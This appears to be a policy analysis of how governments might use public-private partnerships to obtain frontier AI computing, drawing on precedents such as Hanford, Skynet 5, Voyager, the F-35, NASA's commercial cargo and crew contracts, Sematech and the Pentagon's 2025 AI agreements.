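President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The order required the Energy Department to link its computers, data and laboratories in one platform and to demonstrate it on at least one scientific problem within 270 days, by late August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia are among the 24 organisations that signed memoranda of understanding, in which both sides agree to cooperate but commit to little. The mission as a whole is therefore a research programme rather than a PPP, though it can use machines that partnerships have built.

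India takes the least risk with hardware, because the firms own the processors. The scheme buys hours on named types of processor, which are easy to measure. By Hart's reasoning, such a service suits a contract, and India does not need to specify the building. However, the owners can sell to someone else once their commitments end, so India gains cheap access without a lasting facility.

### Can a 25-year contract cope with ageing chips?

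Long contracts suit assets that last, such as viaducts. A computing centre's building and power connection also last, but its processors may be worth replacing after about five years.

The $10 billion concession described earlier needed about $937 million a year, before running costs, to repay its investors over 25 years. If $6 billion of the total went on processors, the firm would still owe about $5.5 billion on them after five years, when it would need to buy new ones.

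A more realistic schedule would repay the processors over five years and the rest over 25. The yearly cost is then about $1.5 billion for the processors and $375 million for the site, or nearly $1.9 billion in all. If each new set of processors costs the same, the charge stays at that level for the whole 25 years. A bid of $937 million would therefore cover only half the yearly cost, and the firm would soon seek to renegotiate.

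Chile's solution of extending a contract until the firm has earned its money would not help much either, because a processor loses most of its value while idle, whereas a road with light traffic can still collect tolls ten years later.

The contract could instead require the firm to keep the centre up to date, but nobody can say what "up to date" will mean in 2045, or whether users will still want the same kind of machine. The firm could meet a target set in processor-hours with old processors, and a target set as a fixed amount of computing may be trivial within a few years. A requirement to match the best commercial centres would not become outdated, but the firm would charge heavily for a risk it cannot control.

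A better arrangement is to split the contract. One firm could build and maintain the site for 25 years, because a government can specify temperature, power supply and security fairly well, and because durable construction saves money. Other firms could supply processors under contracts of three to five years, much as in India. The government would lose some of the benefit of having one firm design everything, and it would need staff who could manage several suppliers. But it could hold a competition each time the processors wore out, and a supplier that bid too low could not count on 20 more years to recover its losses. If the government also owned the site, it could replace the supplier without moving.

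## Forms of partnership in defence and space and how they have performed

Partnerships in defence and space are a closer guide to frontier AI than those for hospitals. A hospital contract can set out most of what the building must do for the next 25 years, but armed forces and space agencies seldom know their needs that far ahead and often have to keep the results secret. They have hired contractors to run state-owned sites, leased privately financed equipment, shared the development of a fighter with allies, paid firms fixed sums for reaching milestones and matched companies' money in a joint research centre.

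### Contractors on state-owned sites

The United States built its first atomic bombs largely at government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) sites. The chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. The government owned the plants and what they produced, and reimbursed the operators' costs.

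DuPont took a fee of one dollar because critics had called it a "merchant of death" for its profits from the First World War, and it wanted to avoid the same accusation. It also gave up any patents from the work, while the government promised to cover its losses. In return, the government got DuPont's industrial judgement. The physicists' design for the first Hanford reactor had 1,500 channels for uranium, but DuPont's engineers insisted on about 500 more as a margin of safety. When the reactor started up in September 1944, it soon shut down because a by-product of the reaction was absorbing neutrons. The operators got it running again by loading uranium into the spare channels.

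DuPont ran the plutonium plant for a one-dollar fee because the United States was at war and nobody else was buying plutonium. It left in 1946, and General Electric took over the plant. A frontier laboratory is unlikely to accept the same fee for similar work.

Contractors now run 16 of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The department has changed the operator of one of them, Los Alamos, twice. The University of California ran it alone until 2006, for about $8 million a year towards the end. The department then hired a company formed by the university, the engineering firm Bechtel and others, and offered up to about $79 million a year. In 2014 a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground store in New Mexico. The department decided not to extend the contract, and another operator took over in 2018. The weapons work continued, because the site, the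 equipment and most of the staff stayed. There was less competition than these changes suggest, though, because the University of California is also a partner in the new operator.

Britain adopted a similar arrangement for the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes and maintains its nuclear warheads. According to Army Technology, the government first handed AWE's management to private firms in 1993. By 2020 Lockheed Martin owned 51 per cent of the managing consortium, and Serco and Jacobs Engineering owned 24.5 per cent each. Newbury Today's *Ministry of Defence to manage AWE in government renationalisation* explains that the consortium owned the operating company, while the Ministry of Defence owned the sites and held a golden share. *AWE to be nationalised by June 2021*, published by the campaign group behind Don't Bank on the Bomb, values the 25-year contract at £25.4 billion,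 or about £1 billion a year.

In November 2020 the ministry announced that it would end the contract early and take over the operating company in mid-2021. Reuters reported that the ministry expected the change to make management of the deterrent more agile and give taxpayers better value. DW's *UK to retake direct control of nuclear warheads site* adds that the decision followed an "in-depth review". *Atomic Weapons Establishment*, by UK Government Investments, the body that manages many of the state's shareholdings, gives a more specific explanation than the ministry did. It describes an effort to improve decisions and oversight at board level, a job the ministry had previously paid the company's private shareholders to do under contract.

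Costs may also have influenced the decision to end the contract. Six months before the announcement, the Public Accounts Committee (2020) had criticised the ministry over three nuclear building projects that were £1.35 billion over budget. Badly designed contracts had left taxpayers with the financial risk and given the contractors little reason to do better. According to Building's *National Audit Office takes ministry to task*, one of the three projects was a warhead assembly plant at AWE. The ministry did not give the overruns as a reason for ending the contract. But if the state already owns the site and bears the losses, a private operator has to contribute considerable skill to justify its fee.

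The return was simpler than most nationalisations because the state had no land or warheads to buy. Exchange Monitor's *U.K. Nationalizing Operations of its Nuclear Weapons Complex* reports that the defence secretary said AWE would still draw on specialists from private firms and manage contracts with those firms.

### Satellites and tankers on private finance

Britain's defence ministry had signed more than 50 private finance deals by 2008. The National Audit Office's *Allocation and management of risk in Ministry of Defence PFI projects* examined eight and found that six had generally given value for money. But the deals took 37 months on average to sign, and the service could be difficult to measure. Staff at the telephone company BT inflated the number of calls they had handled, and the ministry later recovered £1.3 million.

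Skynet 5, a contract for military satellite communications, was among the more successful partnerships. The contractor provided and owned the satellites and ground stations, as a minister explained in Hansard (2001), and the ministry paid for the service. Service began on time in February 2005. The National Audit Office's *Major Projects Report 2005* (2005) gives a forecast cost of £2,775 million, less than 4 per cent above the £2,679 million approved.

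Ministers had promised that the contractor would carry more of the risk (Hansard, 2003). That proved harder than expected because insurance for the satellites became very expensive. The two sides rewrote the deal and paid for a third satellite and parts of a fourth, according to the trade publication IJGlobal. The National Audit Office's *Major Projects Report 2006* (2006) calls the extra satellites "physical assurance" in place of insurance. An insurance payout after a failed launch is of little use to armed forces that depend on the service.

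The contract ended in August 2022, and the ministry did not renew it in the same form. Lovegrove (2019), in *Accounting Officer Assessment*, told Parliament that Airbus, whose subsidiary held the contract, would build the next satellite without competition, but that the ministry intended to open everything else to bidders. In February 2023, a group led by Babcock won the contract to run the system. Because the competition had overrun, the ministry paid Airbus to carry on for up to 18 months (Lee, 2023, *Accounting Officer Assessment*). The state could therefore change operator after almost 20 years, with some overlap, but it still used Airbus for the next satellite.

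Voyager, the air force's tanker aircraft, went much worse. In 2008 the ministry signed a 27-year contract worth £10.5 billion with AirTanker, a company whose shareholders were also its main suppliers. AirTanker owns 14 converted Airbus airliners, which refuel other aircraft in flight and carry troops. It can lease some of them to airlines when the air force does not need them. The National Audit Office's *Delivering multi-role tanker aircraft capability* (2010) could not conclude that the ministry had bought them well:

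- The ministry chose private finance in 1997 without a sound look at the alternatives, mainly because it could not afford to buy aircraft outright.
- The talks lasted more than nine years and delayed the aircraft by five and a half. For the last four years there was only one bidder.
- The project team recommended giving up in 2004. The ministry never developed a proper fallback, partly for fear of unsettling lenders, so it had little to bargain with.
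- It never saw what the subcontractors were charging to design and modify the aircraft.

The official comparison with public purchase was also sensitive to its assumptions. Private finance ranged from 15 per cent cheaper to 5 per cent dearer, depending on the aircraft, the discount rate and how cautious the forecast was. It was dearer in only one of eight tests, but that test used the type of aircraft AirTanker was offering and the Treasury's new discount rate, from which the Treasury had exempted the project. With a spread of 20 percentage points, small claimed savings mean little, including the 4 per cent, or about £100 million, that a minister claimed for Skynet 5.

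The worst problem was adapting to changing needs. The original requirement did not include flying into dangerous places such as Afghanistan. When the need became clear, the ministry left the requirement unchanged to avoid upsetting the negotiations, although fitting protection later would cost several hundred million pounds. The Public Accounts Committee's *Delivering Multi-Tanker Aircraft Capability* (2010) called private finance "inappropriate" for the project and noted that no other country had used it for such aircraft.

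The contract lasts until March 2035 and can be amended only if all parties agree, a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *In-flight Refuelling* (2025). In June 2025 the ministry announced a £170 million upgrade to the aircraft's military systems. It held no competition because only AirTanker had the necessary approvals, know-how and licences, according to the Ministry of Defence's notice *FSTA/00009/VOSE* (2025). By July 2025 the ministry had paid the company about £6 billion, according to Parallel Parliament's *Voyager Aircraft* (2025). In November a minister said the fleet gives value for money, in an answer also reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

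Britain now plans to buy 12 F-35A fighters, which refuel through a rigid boom that the Voyagers lack. Airforce Technology's *RAF will rely on allies to refuel F-35A jets in flight* (2025) reports that the air force will rely on allies' tankers for them. A publicly owned fleet bought in 2008 might also have lacked booms, but the ministry could have invited several firms to fix this.

Private finance probably suited the satellites better than the tankers because satellites cannot be refitted in orbit, so the ministry gave up little freedom by not owning them. Tankers fly for decades and need new equipment as wars and enemies change, and AI models change far more often than tankers.

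### The F-35 and its partner countries

The F-35 fighter is Belfield's main precedent for an allied AI project. Lockheed Martin builds it for the United States and partner countries, which joined its development in three tiers. A country's tier depended on how much it paid, and affected how much technology it received, which subcontracts its firms could bid for and when it got its aircraft. Britain, which contributed about $2 billion, was the only partner in the top tier. Italy and the Netherlands were in the second, and Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey were in the third.

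Belfield puts the F-35's initial research and development cost at $400 billion, and compares it with the cost of a data centre for a training run of 10^29 operations. That figure is the cost of developing and buying the whole American fleet. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, put the total for 2,457 aircraft at $395.7 billion, of which development was only $55.2 billion. Both estimates have since risen. The Pentagon's latest total is $536.3 billion, according to Breaking Defense (2026), and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Price Rising due to New Upgrades, Inflation, More* gives $106.6 billion for research, development and testing. Belfield's figure is nearly four times the later development estimate and about seven times the earlier one.

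Belfield compares an AI project to the F-35, but most of the F-35's cost comes from building thousands of aircraft. Training a model is like the development stage, and copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. The F-35 partners promised only about $4.5 billion towards development, or 8 per cent of the 2012 estimate, and did not have to share overruns. On this record, Belfield's argument that allies would share the cost of an AI project is weak, unless the project required much larger contributions and made every partner pay for overruns.

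The F-35 programme gave its partners work. British firms make about 15 per cent of each aircraft by value, under contracts worth some £22 billion, The Independent reports. But Britain has limited influence over the programme. The National Audit Office's *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025) finds the country heavily dependent on the programme office in Washington. By mid-2025 Britain had received 38 of a planned 138 aircraft. The United States expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying Russian air defence missiles. The expulsion was expensive for both Turkey and the programme, which had to find new makers for hundreds of Turkish parts.

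Belfield describes the F-35 programme as a public-private partnership (PPP), but it is closer to ordinary procurement with several governments as customers under the definition used for infrastructure. The governments share the cost among themselves, while Lockheed Martin neither financed development nor carries the main risk. The US government reimbursed the company's development costs and paid fees on top. Later incentives were also weak. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reports that aircraft arrived an average of 238 days late in 2024, and that the Pentagon kept paying bonuses meant to encourage on-time delivery. The current upgrade is more than $6 billion over its first estimate and at least five years late.

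The Pentagon also failed to buy enough of the technical data needed to maintain the F-35 without Lockheed Martin. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, called this "acquisition malpractice" in 2023, because it gave the company a lasting monopoly on support. In the 2025 financial year, only about one F-35 in four was ready for all its missions at any given time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. Poor access to data is one of several causes, along with parts shortages, software faults and corrosion. The lesson for AI is that a government can own a system and still need the firm's permission, or at least its help, to keep it working.

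### NASA pays for milestones

NASA tried a different kind of contract in 2006, when it needed to replace the space shuttle for carrying cargo to the International Space Station. It offered firms fixed sums for completing agreed steps, such as a design review, an engine test or a flight. If a step cost more than the payment, the firm paid the difference. The firms also had to invest their own money, and they kept the rockets and spacecraft they developed.

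One of the first two winners, Rocketplane Kistler, could not raise enough private money. NASA ended its agreement with the company in 2007, after paying $32 million of a possible $207 million, and used the rest to bring in Orbital Sciences. The other winner, SpaceX, received a total of $396 million in milestone payments and sent its first capsule to the station in 2012. NASA also ordered 12 cargo flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion in 2008, when the company was nearly bankrupt.

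In 2011 NASA used the statistical model it applied to its own projects to estimate what SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would have cost to develop. The model predicted about $4 billion under NASA's traditional methods and $1.7 billion under a more commercial approach. SpaceX had spent about $390 million, including $90 million on an earlier, smaller rocket, and NASA verified the figures.

This impressive result was only partly due to the contract. SpaceX also made most parts itself, accepted more failures than NASA would have, and drew on decades of public research. The commercial crew programme is a better test of such contracts, because two very different firms worked under fixed-price contracts signed in 2014.

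| | SpaceX | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value in 2014 | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Estimated price per seat, according to NASA's inspector general in 2019 | $55 million | $90 million |
| First flight with astronauts | May 2020 | June 2024 |
| Result | Regular flights since November 2020 | Thruster failures and helium leaks; the capsule came home empty |

The two astronauts who flew with Boeing had to wait until March 2025 to return with SpaceX. Boeing has lost about $2 billion on the programme. In November 2025 NASA cut its firm order from six operational flights to four and decided that the next flight would carry only cargo.

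Fixed payments left Boeing's shareholders with most of the loss, though they did not ensure a good spacecraft. The price was not completely fixed, however. NASA's inspector general found in 2019 that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing an extra $287 million, largely to avoid a gap in flights. The inspector general thought most of the extra payment was unnecessary.

The larger benefit came from hiring two firms. If NASA had chosen only Boeing, the more experienced company, it would have depended on Russian capsules for years longer. But hiring two firms does not guarantee that both will remain available, and with Boeing in trouble, NASA now depends on SpaceX. In June 2025, during a quarrel with President Trump, Elon Musk threatened to take SpaceX's capsule out of service. He withdrew the threat within hours, but NASA had no other American vehicle ready to carry astronauts.

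### Sematech and shared research

In 1987, 14 American chip companies founded Sematech, a research consortium based in Austin, Texas, because Japanese firms were overtaking them. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year and the companies matched it. Each member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

Sematech's members first planned to develop manufacturing processes together, but the best firms did not want to share theirs with competitors. Sematech therefore concentrated on the machines that all of them bought. It helped American equipment makers improve their products and set common standards, which benefited every member without revealing anyone's chip designs. Firms outside the consortium also benefited, since the equipment makers could sell to anyone.

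American firms regained the lead in the world chip market in the early 1990s, and Sematech's supporters gave it much of the credit. Critics pointed to other causes, including Japan's economic slump, a trade agreement that opened the Japanese market, and Intel's success in microprocessors. Some smaller companies complained that the government was subsidising their larger rivals, and three members had left Sematech by the start of 1994.

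In a 1996 study, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared members of the Sematech consortium with other American chip firms and found that membership reduced a firm's own research spending by about 9 per cent, or around $300 million across the consortium. This suggests that members stopped duplicating one another's work, which is efficient. But it also suggests that they might have paid for the shared research without a subsidy, because they were saving more than the government put in. Sematech's board seems to have reached the same conclusion, as it decided to do without federal money after 1996.

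AI firms would probably behave like the chipmakers. They have little reason to pool the training methods that give them an advantage, but they could share work on secure data centres, tests for dangerous capabilities or defences against model theft. This shared work would be useful, but it would not give a government a frontier model.

### The Pentagon's agreements with AI firms

The US Defense Department has bought frontier AI mostly through a type of contract related to NASA's. In June 2025 it signed an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, and in July it signed agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same ceiling. The companies were to build prototypes, including AI agents, for military and administrative work.

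Their legal form is the "other transaction", which Congress created for NASA in 1958 and later extended to the Pentagon. It is exempt from most procurement rules, including the standard clauses on inventions and data, so the two sides can negotiate those rights from scratch. This attracts firms that would refuse the usual terms. If the Pentagon chose a firm by competition to build a prototype and the firm completes it, the Pentagon can also give that firm the production contract without a new competition. This saves time but could tie the Pentagon to its first choice.

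The ceilings are a poor guide to actual spending. The OpenAI agreement committed just under $2 million at signing, about 1 per cent of the $200 million maximum. Even the maximum would cover only about two days of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. NASA had real influence over SpaceX in 2008 because its money could keep SpaceX in business, but the Pentagon's money does not have that effect on a leading AI laboratory.

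The department has not published the full terms, so outsiders cannot check who owns what. The companies almost certainly still own their general models and the weights, since they trained them with private money before the agreements began. The department gets the right to use them, and perhaps wider rights in software written specially for it. Its dispute with Anthropic over two restrictions on military use shows that it had not bought unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, Claude. The department had other suppliers, although President Trump allowed the military six months to stop using Claude.

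These agreements are short, and the firms share little of the risk of a common project. They are procurement through flexible contracts rather than PPPs. They could come to resemble NASA's programmes more closely if the department paid larger sums for specific results and the firms also invested their own money.

### How the forms compare

| Form | Who owns the results? | How secret is the work? | How fast was it? | Can the state change supplier? |
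|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOCO | The state | Very; the state controls the site and vets the staff | Very fast in wartime; later building projects ran years late | Yes; a new operator takes over the same site and staff |
| Private finance | The firm, at least until the contract ends | Secret enough for military satellites | Skynet 5 on time; Voyager five and a half years late | Hardly, before the contract ends |
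| Shared development (F-35) | Governments own the aircraft; the contractor controls much of the data | Allies share some secrets, according to their tier | Slow, with repeated delays | Hardly at all |
| Milestone payments | The firm | Limited, because the firm also sells to others | SpaceX fast; Boeing slow | Yes, as long as a second firm succeeds |
| Research consortium | The members share them | Weak between members, who hold back their best methods | Useful results within about five years | It does not need to, because members remain separate suppliers |
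| Agreements with AI firms | The firm owns its models; the state may have rights in the prototypes | Depends on where the model runs | Fast, because the models already exist | Yes so far, with some disruption |

A government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) site gives the state the best combination of ownership, secrecy and freedom to change supplier. Its drawbacks for AI are that the state pays for everything and that the site cannot easily attract people who want shares in a fast-growing company. Milestone payments are much cheaper for the state and, in the best cases, faster, but the firm owns what it builds and may become the only supplier.

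### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

Frontier AI meets two of the conditions behind NASA's success unusually well. Several American firms can do the work, so a government can hire two and drop one. These firms also have many private customers and investors, so they can put in their own money and survive a failed project. SpaceX had far fewer commercial customers in 2006 than any leading AI laboratory has today.

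NASA could check whether a capsule had docked, but a clear test of success is harder to provide for an AI model. A government can test whether a model finds flaws in a network or runs on a secure computer without an internet connection. It cannot test as clearly whether the model will behave well in a crisis, and a firm that knows the test can train its model to pass. Milestone payments therefore suit defined tools better than general promises of safety. The government would also need to keep some of its tests secret and employ people who can interpret the results. The British ministry lacked such people in the early years of the Voyager project.

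Frontier AI does not meet the condition of stable needs. Skynet 5 worked under a long contract because the ministry knew roughly what it wanted from a satellite. For AI models, agreements of one or two years would avoid the problem that arose with Voyager, as long as the government built its systems so that it could replace one model with another.

The last condition is that the government can carry on when a supplier fails or refuses. It could at Hanford and Los Alamos, where it owned the site and the results, but not with the F-35, because it lacked the data. The Pentagon's AI agreements look more like the F-35, but a better contract could fix much of that by having the firm install a copy of its model on a government-owned site and license the government to keep using it for a fixed period after the contract ends. The copy would be out of date within months, but the government could bring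 in a second supplier in that time if it had already tested one.

Of the forms tried so far, only a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) site routinely lets officials decide what a laboratory researches next, because the state pays for the whole programme. To do the same for frontier AI, the state would have to match a leading firm's computing bill of nearly $40 billion a year and persuade some of its researchers to move.
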